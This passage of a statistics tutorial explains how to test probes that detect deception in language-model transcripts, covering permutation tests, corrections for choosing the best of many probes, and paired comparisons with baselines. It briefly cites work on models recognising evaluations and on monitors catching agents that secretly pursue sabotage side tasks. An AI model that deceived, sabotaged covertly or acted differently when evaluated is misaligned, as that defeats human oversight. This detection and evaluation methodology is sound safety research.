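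The alternative is the shuffled-label baseline described earlier, in which the analyst shuffles the labels before training and repeats the whole procedure, including any tuning, M times. This tests the procedure rather than one trained probe. It is the right choice when the developers picked a layer by its score on the test cases, provided every repetition also picks its own best layer.

Refitting is also necessary with cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest. For example, suppose a dataset has four deceptive and four honest transcripts, and a program always predicts the more common label in its training data. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the program trains on seven transcripts and predicts the label of the eighth. If the eighth is deceptive, the training data has three deceptive and four honest transcripts, so the program wrongly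 predicts "honest". The reverse happens when the eighth is honest, so the program gets all eight wrong. Refitting on shuffled labels also gives zero correct every time, so this score is normal for the procedure, although a comparison with coin-tossing would suggest a serious error.

Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López (2017), in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, refitted classifiers on shuffled labels in 2,331 experiments, using eight learning methods and 65 datasets. They compared the p-values with F-scores, which combine the share of positive cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The p-value was 0.045 or lower in 1,559 experiments, and of those, 41% had an F-score below 0.9 and 12% had one below 0.5. A classifier can therefore clearly exploit a relationship between features and labels and still be too inaccurate to use.

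### Which labels can change places?

The shuffle has to match how the labels could have been arranged under the null hypothesis. A small example, worked by hand, shows how much this matters.

Suppose there are eight transcripts in two families, one about a failed email and one about a missed sales target. Each family has two deceptive transcripts (D) and two honest ones (H). The probe scores all four email transcripts above every sales transcript, and within each family it scores both deceptive transcripts above both honest ones. From highest to lowest score, the labels are DDHH DDHH. Of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one deceptive and one honest transcript, the probe misorders the four that combine an honest email transcript with a deceptive sales one, so its AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75.

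If we ignore the families, there are 70 ways to place four D's among eight positions. Of these, one misorders no pairs, one misorders one, two misorder two, three misorder three and five misorder four. These 12 arrangements, which include the real one, have an AUROC of at least 0.75, so the p-value is 12/70, or 0.17.

But the design guaranteed two deceptive transcripts per family, so most of those arrangements were less relevant or impossible. Shuffling within families allows six arrangements in each, or 36 altogether. In all 36, the probe correctly orders the four pairs of a deceptive email and an honest sales transcript, and gets the four pairs of an honest email and a deceptive sales transcript wrong. It can reach 12 only by ordering all four pairs within each family correctly, which happens in 1 of the 36 arrangements, so the p-value is 0.028. The free shuffle gave a much larger p-value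 because its null distribution included the difference between families, which is unrelated to deception in this design.

The within-family shuffle also protects against a false alarm. If deceptive transcripts were more common in the email family, a probe that recognised only emails would appear to detect deception under a free shuffle. It would have no advantage under a within-family shuffle, because the null hypothesis there is that labels and scores are independent within each family. *Discriminative Calibration* (Yao and Domke, 2023) uses this kind of shuffle to check statistical software. Yao and Domke train a classifier to distinguish correct parameter values from those the software produces, keeping each batch of related examples on one side of the split between training and validation. They then permute the validation labels within each batch while keeping the classifier fixed. Their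 published algorithm omits the added 1, so it can return a p-value of zero.

When every transcript in a family has the same label, shuffling labels within the family changes nothing, so the analyst must shuffle them between whole families. Suppose 10 of the 20 invented families were entirely deceptive and 10 entirely honest, and the probe's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.1 but no relationship with deception. As before, the design effect would be 2.9. The chance difference between the two groups' average scores would typically be 1.7 times as large as shuffling individual transcripts implies, so a one-sided test at 0.05 based on that shuffling would reject a true null hypothesis about 17% of the time.

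Shuffling whole families fixes this, but the number of families then limits how low the p-value can go. With 20 families, there are 184,756 ways to choose which 10 are deceptive, which is plenty. With six families, there are only 20 ways to choose which three are deceptive, so a one-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.05, even if each family contains a thousand transcripts. With four families, two of them deceptive, it can't be lower than 1/6.

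In one of Nadaf's experiments, whether the result was statistically significant depended on the unit of analysis. The experiment restricted which changes fine-tuning could make to a model's weights, to try to limit misalignment. A permutation-style test that treated each of 195 test responses as independent gave a p-value of 0.033. When Nadaf grouped the responses by prompt, the estimated effect was larger but the p-value rose to 0.052.

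Near-copies also have to keep a shared label when the analyst refits the probe on shuffled labels. Suppose every transcript has a near-copy with the same label, and some pairs are split between the training and test sets. A probe that only memorises its training cases will score well. If the analyst shuffles each label separately, a transcript and its copy will have different labels about half the time, so memorising will stop working and the real score will look impressive by comparison. Keeping a shared label for each pair prevents this, because memorising then works as well on shuffled labels as on real ones, and the p-value won't be small.

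### Why some shuffles are invalid

Shuffled datasets all reuse the same cases, so they aren't independent draws from a null distribution like the datasets in a basic Monte Carlo test. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, point out that Phipson and Smyth's argument is incomplete because it overlooks this difference. They prove that the formula with the added 1 is still valid if the allowed shuffles form a group. This means that leaving the data alone counts as a shuffle, another allowed shuffle undoes each one, and two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single allowed one. Applying all the allowed shuffles to any of the resulting datasets then produces the same collection, so under the null hypothesis the real dataset is equally likely to be any member of it.

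Shuffling within families satisfies these conditions, and so does shuffling whole families of equal size. "Balanced" permutations, which several published analyses have used, do not. A balanced permutation moves exactly half of the positive cases into the negative group and half of the negative cases into the positive group. This excludes every dataset that closely resembles the real one. Those datasets would keep most of any chance difference, so leaving them out makes the real score rank too high. Hemerik and Goeman (2020) warn in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* that such tests tend to reject true null hypotheses far too often.

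The paper's title refers to an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. A lady tasted eight cups of tea, four of which had the milk poured first, and had to pick out those four. The experimenter had randomised the order, so if she couldn't tell the difference, her chance of picking all four was 1/70. Her chance of getting at least three was 17/70, or 24%. These figures hold even if she had a favourite pattern of guesses, because they depend only on the experimenter's randomisation.

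The same reasoning applies when researchers decide at random which runs of a model will include an instruction to deceive. They can reassign the labels using the original random procedure, without assuming anything about how similar the runs are. If a judge instead labels what a model did of its own accord, nobody randomised the labels, so the analyst has to argue that the transcripts would be exchangeable under the null hypothesis. The most obvious reason they might not be is that some transcripts belong to the same family.

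### Shuffling features within a class

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) discusses label permutation and a second test, whose null hypothesis is that features are independent within each class. The second test keeps the labels fixed and shuffles the values of each feature separately within each class, for example among the deceptive transcripts and then among the honest ones. This preserves each feature's relationship with the label but removes any relationship between features within a class. A small p-value is evidence that the classifier uses the dependence between features within a class.

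For example, one feature might record whether a model represents a claim as true, and another whether it asserts the claim. If a transcript counts as deceptive when the two disagree, and true and false claims are equally common in both classes, then neither feature alone predicts deception, but together they identify it perfectly. Shuffling each feature separately within each class makes the pairing random, so no classifier can beat chance on the shuffled data. A classifier that had learned to compare the features would therefore pass this test easily.

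A classifier that adds up evidence from separate words might fail this test and still be accurate, because failing suggests only that the classifier doesn't benefit from combinations of features. The result is also harder to interpret for a probe than for a text-only classifier. Word counts are natural units, but the components of an activation vector depend on the choice of coordinates, and features that are independent in one coordinate system may be dependent in another.

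### Checking a test before using it

An analyst can check whether a test is valid by running it on simulated data. The fraction of datasets in which the test rejects a true null hypothesis estimates its false rejection rate, and the fraction in which it detects a planted effect of known size estimates its power for that effect. With 1,000 simulated null datasets, a correct test at the 0.05 level should usually reject between 3.6% and 6.4% of the time.

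*Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, checked its analysis on artificial representations in which one component was exactly zero. With either 10 or 100 observations, the analysis wrongly detected one kind of effect in 6.1–6.5% of cases and another in 3.6–5.0%. The worst rate was 14%, in the narrowest representations. The language models in the study had representations at least 768 components wide, where the rates were closer to 5%, so the check supports using the analysis on those models but not on models with much narrower representations.

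The simulated null data must reproduce any feature of the real data that could invalidate the test. Shuffling individual labels to create the null data and then applying a test that shuffles individual labels is circular, because the first shuffle removes any family structure that could invalidate the test. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which looks for characteristics of questions that make language models more likely to fail, measured false reports by shuffling the models' errors 50,000 times. This checks whether the search itself produces spurious findings, but not whether clusters of similar questions would produce them.

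*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) has a better way to detect when persona attributes interact to affect a model's answers. It starts with real answers from three models and rebuilds each answer from group averages plus the remainder with a random sign. The result resembles real data but contains no interactions, so anything a method flags is a false positive. Planting interactions then shows how many the method finds. The main simulation never fits the additive model that the tested method relies on, so it doesn't build in that model's assumptions.

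*Measurement Under Selection* checked the power of its audit procedure by planting a characteristic that raised a model's error rate from a baseline of 40%. For the procedure to confirm the characteristic about 80% of the time, the increase had to be 36–37 percentage points in two of the audits and 46–47 points in an audit of LongBench, a benchmark of long documents. When such an audit finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the model has no smaller weaknesses.

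Power also depends heavily on whether the labels vary within families or only between them. Suppose deceptive transcripts score 0.4 standard deviations higher than honest ones on average, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61, and scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within families. If each of the 20 families contains 10 transcripts of each kind, a within-family shuffle will detect the difference more than 99% of the time. With the same number of transcripts, but 10 families entirely deceptive and 10 entirely honest, shuffling whole families will detect it only about 73% of the time.

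Nadaf ran checks of this kind before measuring anything on a model, and lists six simulations. One tested the false rejection rate and power of a paired test. The rejection rate was at or below the nominal level and the test recovered the planted effect, though the list includes no figures. Two others checked that a statistic kept its spread as the number of dimensions grew and that it increased with the size of a planted effect.

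The remaining three simulations led Nadaf to change the design. The first showed that the share of answers below a threshold was a fragile measure, because the language model that judged alignment used only about ten distinct scores, so Nadaf made the average score the main measure. The second showed that ratios were uninformative when the denominator might be zero, so Nadaf reported a ratio only if the denominator's confidence interval excluded zero. The third concerned whether bad training data from several domains did more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. When each domain's simulated effect levelled off as data increased, adding the effects produced an apparent interaction where none existed. Nadaf therefore trained separate models on each domain's exact share of the data and used the sum of their measured effects as the null.

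## Testing the best of many candidates

The tests so far assume a single probe that its developers fixed before seeing the evaluation data. But developers often train a probe on every layer of a model, or try dozens of prompts, and report whichever scores best. The best of many scores tends to be high even if every candidate performs at chance, so comparing it with the score expected from a single chance-level classifier makes the p-value too small.

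*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports six probes for recognising evaluations, each at its best-performing layer, with AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, show how much choosing the best layer can raise the AUROC by chance. They trained probes on every second layer of four language models to separate correct medical answers from incorrect ones, and reported the layer that scored best on the held-out cases. With shuffled training labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer's AUROC ranged from about 0.50 to 0.62.

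### The best of t guessers

Suppose t classifiers each guess the labels of n cases, independently of one another, and each guess is right with probability p. Let F(k) be the binomial probability that one classifier gets at most k cases right. The best classifier gets at most k right only if all t of them do, so

P(max ≤ k) = F(k)ᵗ.

The probability that the best score is exactly k is F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ. Multiplying this by k, summing over k from 0 to n and dividing by n gives the expected best accuracy. The p-value for an observed best score of k is the probability that the best guesser scores at least k, which is 1 − F(k − 1)ᵗ.

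If the developers of the invented probe tried 40 candidates, the null model is 40 guessers, each labelling 400 transcripts. Each guesser averages 200 correct decisions, with a standard deviation of 10. The largest of 40 independent normal values is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best guesser averages about 221.6 correct decisions, an accuracy of 55.4%. The ordinary cut-off of 217 is too low, because at least one of the 40 guessers reaches it about 87% of the time. A valid test at the 0.05 level needs a cut-off of 231.

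A score of 222 would have a p-value of 0.016 for a single candidate, but 0.47 for the best of 40. The best of 40 guessers exceeds the expected best accuracy nearly half the time, so that accuracy is not a significance threshold.

In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) propose replacing the usual chance baseline with the expected maximum accuracy under random guessing when researchers choose among prompts. For ten prompts on 100 binary cases, this baseline is more than 7 percentage points above 50%. With 1,000 cases, raising it that far would take more than 10,000 prompts, because the spread of accuracy shrinks with the number of cases while the maximum grows slowly with the number of prompts.

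Yauney and Mimno tested six language models on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 prompts in each of 288 experiments. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 experiments but the expected maximum in only 199, so 22% of the prompts that beat chance failed the stricter test. They also checked which baseline better predicts whether the chosen prompt will beat chance on new cases. Ordinary chance was slightly more accurate (82% against 79%), but it often predicted success for prompts that then failed. Prompts that beat the expected maximum were more likely to succeed than those that beat ordinary chance.

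*Beware the Null Hypothesis* (Forman and Cohen, 2005) provides tables of critical values for the best of a set of random classifiers. The tables cover accuracy, F-score, AUROC and the number of true positives among the ten highest-scoring cases. Forman and Cohen warn that the risk of mistaking luck for skill is greatest when the test set has few positives or few negatives, no matter how large the training set is.

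A classifier that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5. With n₁ positive cases, n₀ negative cases and no ties, the variance of its AUROC is (n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀). For 200 deceptive and 200 honest transcripts, the standard deviation is 0.029, so the best of 40 such classifiers has an expected AUROC of about 0.56. For 10 deceptive and 390 honest transcripts, the standard deviation is 0.093 and the expected best is about 0.70.

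The best-of-t null is stricter than ordinary chance but still weak, because rejecting it rules out only lucky guessing among the t candidates. The probe's 332 correct decisions have a p-value below 10⁻³⁸ even as the best of 40 candidates, and the text-only classifier's 320 would also easily reject the null.

Selection is a much more serious problem for the probe's 12-case lead. Suppose the developers tried 40 probes and only one text-only classifier, all with a long-run accuracy of 80%, and the probes make independent errors. The number of cases each probe gets right has a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 8, so the best probe averages about 337 correct, and at least one reaches 332 about 95% of the time. A lead of 12 would then be smaller than luck alone usually produces.

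### Correlated candidates

Probes on neighbouring layers read similar activations and tend to make the same mistakes, so 40 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 40 independent guessers. Suppose that, under the null hypothesis, any two candidates' counts have a correlation of 0.9. Each count is then the sum of a shared part with 90% of the variance and a separate part with 10%. Candidates differ only in their separate parts, so the expected gain from choosing the best one is multiplied by √0.1, falling from 21.6 cases to 6.8. The expected best accuracy is then 51.7%, and the cut-off falls from 231 to about 223.

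The independent formula would be safe here but would miss some real effects. The same is true of the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of candidates and is valid under any form of dependence.

A permutation test can account for the correlation between candidates without estimating it. The analyst computes all 40 scores with the real labels and records the best. Then the analyst shuffles the labels, recomputes all 40 scores and again records the best, which may come from a different layer each time. After M shuffles, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + M), where b is the number of shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the best real score. Every candidate must get the same shuffle, because separate shuffles would break the correlation. If the candidates were trained on any of the test cases, the analyst has to refit all of them after each shuffle.

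Refitting can take little compute. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to look for signs that a model has memorised benchmark questions. The regression's predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. These weights depend only on the activations, so the analyst can compute them once per layer and reuse them for every shuffle. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers and 2,000 items take seconds on a laptop once the activations are available.

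*A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019) instead estimates the correlation between the candidates' scores from the data and uses it to derive one critical value for all of them. Two classifiers' scores are more strongly correlated the more often both are right on the same cases. The test doesn't rely on shuffled labels, so its null hypothesis can set performance at a required level instead of at chance.

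The search includes every choice developers made by looking at the scores, not just the choice of layer. In one example, *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) treats five models for predicting cancer, each with five possible thresholds, as 25 candidates to assess on 190 cases.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how a p-value changes as the permutation test includes more of the search. The paper compares two rankings of 192 attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. Four heads that mattered when removed were all among the top 38 on a measure of text copying. The p-value was 0.0013 with that measure and cut-off. It rose to 0.0037 when each shuffle was scored using the best of three cut-offs, and to 0.0133 when the best of three measures was used as well. The result is still significant at the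 0.05 level, but the correction covers only the alternatives included in the test.

Outsiders can make these corrections only if developers report how many candidates they tried. Yauney and Mimno looked at a random sample of 20 papers on prompting from a 2023 conference. They found three that explicitly reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of times the validation set was used.

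### Choosing on separate data

Developers can avoid the correction by choosing the probe on validation data and testing it once on cases not used in the choice. The probe then counts as a single classifier fixed in advance, however many others they tried. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for whether language models recognise evaluations, also uses separate data for selection. For each of six judge models, it searches all combinations of up to five questions for the one with the highest AUROC on a calibration set of about 130 transcripts, 20% of the data. At least 11 questions are available, which gives more than 1,000 combinations, so the winner's AUROC is probably inflated on the calibration set but would not be on the remaining transcripts.

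Splitting the data reduces power. Suppose one of the 40 invented probes has a true accuracy of 60%, the other 39 perform at chance, and all errors are independent. A best-of-40 test on all 400 transcripts rejects the null hypothesis about 84% of the time. If the developers instead choose a probe on 200 transcripts and test it on the other 200, they reject the null only about 64% of the time, partly because they sometimes choose a probe that performs at chance. With few cases, a permutation test of the maximum is therefore often the better way to test whether any candidate has skill.

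Separate data are better for estimating the chosen probe's accuracy. In the earlier example of 40 probes, each with a true accuracy of 80%, the winner would score about 84% on the data used to choose it and 80% on average on new cases. Correcting the p-value doesn't remove that exaggeration. As with training data, each scenario family has to stay entirely on one side of the split.

The validation data must also resemble what developers would have before deployment. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on textbook-style questions and tested them on separate questions, both in textbook style and rewritten as patient queries, clinical notes and casual posts. When they chose the best layer for each style using that style's test cases, the average AUROC was 0.095 lower for the rewritten questions than for the textbook ones. When they chose one layer using only textbook questions, the drop was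 0.160. Different layers may really suit different styles, which could explain some of the difference between the two drops, but developers can't choose a layer for a style they have no examples of.

### Equal tuning effort

Using a separate test set corrects for lucky results in a search, but a method that was tuned more may still perform better. If developers try 40 versions of a probe and one version of a text-only classifier, the probe may win on new cases because they found better settings for it, not because activations are more informative than text. In a fair comparison, developers try a similar number of versions of each method, choose the best version of each on the same validation data, and compare those two on the same test data. The comparisons by Kazei and by Sandoval and Topcu, described earlier, did not meet this standard because the probe had the larger search.

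Adding features to a baseline can make it weaker. Braun simulated two groups of items that differed in surface features but not in whether a model had memorised them. The test statistic was the probe's largest lead in accuracy, across all layers, over a baseline that used surface features. Although the test recomputed this maximum each time it shuffled the labels, its false rejection rate rose from 3% with 96 baseline features to 99% with 1,200. The baseline's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, because the extra features made the useful pattern harder to learn from a limited sample. Shuffling the labels also removed the surface difference between the groups, so the null model didn't account for a probe that learned this difference better than the baseline did. Braun's final test instead compares layers with one another using weights fixed in advance, so the baseline's accuracy cancels out and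 there is no search over layers.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) is the clearest example of an advantage that shrank when the baselines improved. It tests whether probes built on sparse autoencoder features beat probes built directly on activations, using 113 classification datasets and mainly the model Gemma-2-9B. The baselines were five learning methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, with ten settings each. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, first choosing among only the baselines and then among the baselines and the autoencoder probes.

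With plentiful, balanced training data, the autoencoder probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUROC. This can happen when an extra candidate sometimes scores best on validation data by luck. Adding them also didn't help on average when training data were scarce or the classes were imbalanced.

Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's largest value in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted this pooling for the autoencoder probes alone, the share of datasets on which those probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then added a probe to the baselines that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and used validation data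 to choose between pooled and last-token versions for both the autoencoder probes and the baselines. The share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the wins had depended on the weaker baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues favoured the baselines by working on the layer where the baselines did best, but they also favoured the autoencoders by using average test scores to narrow them down. They acknowledge that further tuning of the autoencoder probes might reverse the result. Their finding concerns prediction, whereas the random autoencoders described earlier also cast doubt on measures of interpretability.

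In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) agree that the stronger baselines reduced the apparent advantage. But they caution that baselines may not explain every disagreement between papers, which also differ in models, data and feature selection. They are also cautious when a baseline wins. In one benchmark on controlling the language of a model's replies, a simple activation direction scored 84.5 and its autoencoder counterpart scored 42.3. The two methods had different layers available and their best settings used different ones, so the result doesn't establish that the autoencoder's features caused the 42-point gap.

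## Comparing a classifier with a baseline on the same cases

Suppose the developers chose the probe and the text-only classifier fairly before running both on the 400 invented transcripts. The probe was right on 332 and the text-only classifier on 320. The null hypothesis is that the two are equally accurate in the long run. The totals aren't enough to test it, because the strength of the evidence depends on how often the two classifiers disagree.

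### Cases on which the classifiers disagree

Here are two sets of counts that produce the same totals.

| Outcome | High disagreement | Low disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 290 | 316 |
| Only the probe right | 42 | 16 |
| Only the text-only classifier right | 30 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 38 | 64 |

Let *u* be the probability that only the probe is right on a new case, *v* the probability that only the text-only classifier is right, and *w* the probability that both are. The probe's long-run accuracy is *w* + *u* and the text-only classifier's is *w* + *v*, so the two are equal exactly when *u* = *v*. Cases that both get right or both get wrong therefore provide no evidence about which classifier is more accurate.

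McNemar's exact test uses only the disagreements. Quinn McNemar introduced the original, large-sample version in 1947. If *u* = *v* and the cases are independent, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either classifier. If the probe is ahead, winning *b* of the *n* disagreements, the two-sided p-value is twice the probability of at least *b* heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin. The calculation doesn't depend on the classifiers' common accuracy or the overlap in their errors, which made this a composite null hypothesis.

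In the low-disagreement version, 6,196 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses contain 16 or more heads, a probability of 0.0059. Doubling this gives a p-value of 0.012. In the high-disagreement version, the p-value for 42 or more heads in 72 tosses is about 0.2. The probe leads by three percentage points in both versions, but only the low-disagreement version is good evidence that the probe is more accurate.

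The p-value does not measure the size of the lead. A split of 16 to 4 gives a p-value of 0.012 whether the evaluation set has 400 cases or 40,000, but the lead is 3 percentage points with 400 cases and 0.03 percentage points with 40,000.

Labelling errors likewise affect the comparison only where the classifiers disagree, because correcting a label changes both scores equally when the verdicts match. When the verdicts differ, correcting the label turns one classifier's win into the other's. Correcting four wrong labels among the probe's 16 wins would change the split from 16–4 to 12–8 and the p-value from 0.012 to 0.5. A human can easily recheck these 20 transcripts, preferably without knowing which classifier gave which verdict.

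The exact test is conservative: it rejects a true null hypothesis less often than the cut-off allows. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false rejection rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a cut-off of 0.05, the exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false rejection rate isn't guaranteed to stay below the cut-off, but it stayed below 5% in every scenario, and the test had more power than the exact version. The mid-p value is 0.007 for the low-disagreement example and 0.16 for the high-disagreement one, so the choice between the two versions doesn't affect either verdict. With five or fewer disagreements, the exact p-value can't be lower than 0.0625,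 however large the evaluation set.

A difference in accuracy may also come from only one kind of error. Suppose the 16 transcripts that only the probe got right were all honest, and the 4 that only the text-only classifier got right were all deceptive. The probe's FPR would then be 8 points lower than the text-only classifier's, but its TPR would also be 2 points lower. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.00003 on the honest transcripts and 0.125 on the deceptive ones. The probe may just have a stricter threshold, in which case moving the text-only classifier's threshold might be enough to lower its FPR.

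### How large is the lead?

Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the case-by-case differences between two systems rather than from their separate scores. The difference is +1 when only the probe is right, −1 when only the text-only classifier is right, and 0 otherwise. With *b* wins and *c* losses in *N* independent cases, the standard error of the lead is approximately

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*] / *N*.

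The standard error of the difference between the two scores is 2.1 percentage points in the high-disagreement version, which gives a 95% interval of about −1.1 to 7.1 points. In the low-disagreement version, the standard error is 1.1 points and the interval is 0.8 to 5.2. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of transcripts would give a standard error of 2.7 points and an interval of −2.4 to 8.4 in both versions.

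Pairing helps because both classifiers tend to get the same cases wrong. If their standard errors are SE₁ and SE₂ and their correctness has correlation *r* across cases, the squared standard error of the difference is SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* SE₁SE₂. Here *r* is 0.41 with high disagreement and 0.84 with low disagreement. Miller suggests that reports comparing models include the paired differences, their standard errors and these correlations, because readers can't calculate them from the two accuracies.

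The number of cases a comparison needs also depends on the variance of the differences. For a two-sided test at 0.05 with 80% power, it is about 7.85 times that variance, divided by the square of the lead. Detecting a three-point lead takes about 1,560 transcripts at the high rate of disagreement and about 430 at the low one. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. That figure uses a variance of 1/9, but the example's assumptions (scores uniform between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) imply 1/12, which would reduce the number of questions to about 727. An evaluation with a few hundred cases will therefore often miss a three-point lead.

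### Testing against a margin

An operator may not want to replace an existing monitor to gain a fraction of a point. Let Δ be the probe's long-run lead and δ the smallest lead that would justify the change. The null hypothesis becomes Δ ≤ δ, and rejecting it supports the claim that the probe leads by more than δ. The operator has to choose δ before seeing the results, based on factors such as the cost of giving a monitor access to activations.

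With δ = 2 points, the observed lead in the low-disagreement version is 1 point, or 0.9 standard errors, above the margin, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.18. The data are therefore weak evidence of a lead above 2 points, even though they give a p-value of 0.012 against equality. At a one-sided cut-off of 0.05, they support a lead of more than about 1.2 points.

This calculation uses a normal approximation because the coin-tossing argument no longer works. If the true lead is δ and the classifiers disagree on a share ψ of cases, a disagreement favours the probe with probability (ψ + δ)/(2ψ), which depends on the unknown ψ. Substituting the observed 5% for ψ gives a probability of 0.7, and a coin with that bias lands heads at least 16 times in 20 about 24% of the time. This p-value differs somewhat from the one given by the normal approximation, but neither is close to low enough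 to reject the null.

A negative margin is useful when the new classifier has some other advantage. If the probe takes much less compute to run, the operator might accept a loss of up to 2 points of accuracy and test the null hypothesis that Δ ≤ −2. In the high-disagreement version, the test rejects this hypothesis with a one-sided p-value of about 0.009. The data in that version are too weak to establish that the probe is more accurate, but they are good evidence that it isn't more than 2 points worse.

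### Comparing two p-values

A common shortcut is to test the probe and the baseline separately against chance, and declare the probe better if only its result is significant. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern criticised this kind of inference in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

Suppose an evaluation has 100 balanced transcripts, and the probe classifies 60 correctly and the text-only classifier 57. Tested against chance, their one-sided p-values are 0.028 and 0.097, so only the probe passes at 0.05. But the probe got just three more transcripts right than the text-only classifier, which is too few to show that it is better. If the two disagreed on 33 transcripts and the probe was right on 18 of them, McNemar's two-sided p-value would be 0.73. Even if they disagreed on only three and the probe was right on all of them,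 it would be 0.25.

Checking whether the classifiers' separate confidence intervals overlap can lead to the opposite mistake. In the low-disagreement version, the intervals are 79–87% for the probe and 76–84% for the text-only classifier. They overlap a great deal even though the paired test finds a difference, because they don't account for both classifiers having labelled the same transcripts.

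### When wins come in families

McNemar's test assumes independent cases, but the 400 transcripts come from 20 scenario families, and the wins and losses may cluster within them.

Miller gives a paired standard error that allows for this. For equal-sized families, let L be the number of cases in a family that only the probe gets right, minus the number that only the baseline gets right, and let L̄ be the average of L over all families. The standard error of the overall lead is the square root of the sum of (L − L̄)² over all families, divided by *N*. A lead of 12 across 20 families gives L̄ = 0.6.

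If the 16 wins and 4 losses all fall in different families, the standard error is 0.9 points, slightly smaller than the one that ignores families. If instead two families contain eight wins each and a third contains all four losses, the standard error rises to 2.9 points. With the multiplier of 2.09 for 20 families, the 95% interval is then −3.1 to 9.1 points, so the probe's lead could easily be due to the choice of scenarios.

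The problem is clearer in an exact test that treats each family as a unit. If the probe and the text-only classifier are interchangeable within each family, swapping their names throughout any family gives an equally likely result. Only three families have a non-zero net lead (8, 8 and −4), so there are eight equally likely ways to assign the signs. Four of them give a total of at least 12 in one direction or the other, so the p-value is 0.5 instead of 0.012. When the wins and losses fall in 20 different families, the same test still gives 0.012.

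### Comparing AUROCs

An analyst can compute how much each case contributes to AUROC, even though AUROC isn't a simple count of correct cases. Suppose the probe scores a deceptive transcript above 190 of the 200 honest ones, and the text-only classifier scores it above 170. The transcript's contributions are 0.95 and 0.85, a difference of 0.10. The average of these differences over all deceptive transcripts is the difference in AUROC. An honest transcript's contribution is the share of deceptive transcripts that score above it, and averaging the differences over all honest transcripts gives the same result.

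DeLong's test, which Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published in 1988, uses these contributions to estimate the standard error. The variance of the difference in AUROC is approximately S₁²/*n*₁ + S₀²/*n*₀, where S₁² is the variance of the differences among the *n*₁ deceptive transcripts and S₀² is their variance among the *n*₀ honest ones. The formula includes both terms because a new evaluation would contain new transcripts of both kinds.

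Suppose the AUROCs are 0.90 and 0.87, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 among the deceptive transcripts and 0.20 among the honest ones. The standard error is √(0.15²/200 + 0.20²/200), or about 0.018. The lead of 0.03 is 1.7 standard errors, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.09. The test assumes that the cases are independent, that there are enough of them for a normal approximation, and that the classifiers were fixed beforehand. It can fail badly when one model is nested in the other and both are fitted to the same data.

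The paired bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error. The analyst draws 200 deceptive and 200 honest transcripts with replacement, keeps both classifiers' scores for each transcript drawn, and recomputes the difference in AUROC. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. If transcripts come in families, the analyst has to draw whole families. The simulated differences centre on the observed lead rather than on zero, so a p-value requires an extra step. Chandrahas (2026) describes a version for average scores in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models. This version shifts the case-by-case differences to have a mean of zero before resampling.

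The bootstrap also works for other statistics, such as the TPR at a fixed FPR, as long as the analyst resets both thresholds in every resample. The gap in TPR can be much larger than the gap in AUROC. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false and used them to monitor AI agents for sabotage. On tasks from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents secretly pursue a harmful side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. But with thresholds set for a 1% FPR, the share of steps flagged from the start of the sabotage onwards was at least 25 percentage points higher for one probe on the largest Qwen model than for a monitor using the language model Kimi K3.

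In a swap test, the analyst tosses a coin for each transcript to decide whether to exchange the two classifiers' scores, then recomputes the difference in AUROC. Repeating this M times gives a Monte Carlo p-value by the usual formula. The null hypothesis is that the two scores for each transcript are exchangeable. When the scores are 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, swapping them and comparing accuracies is equivalent to McNemar's exact test.

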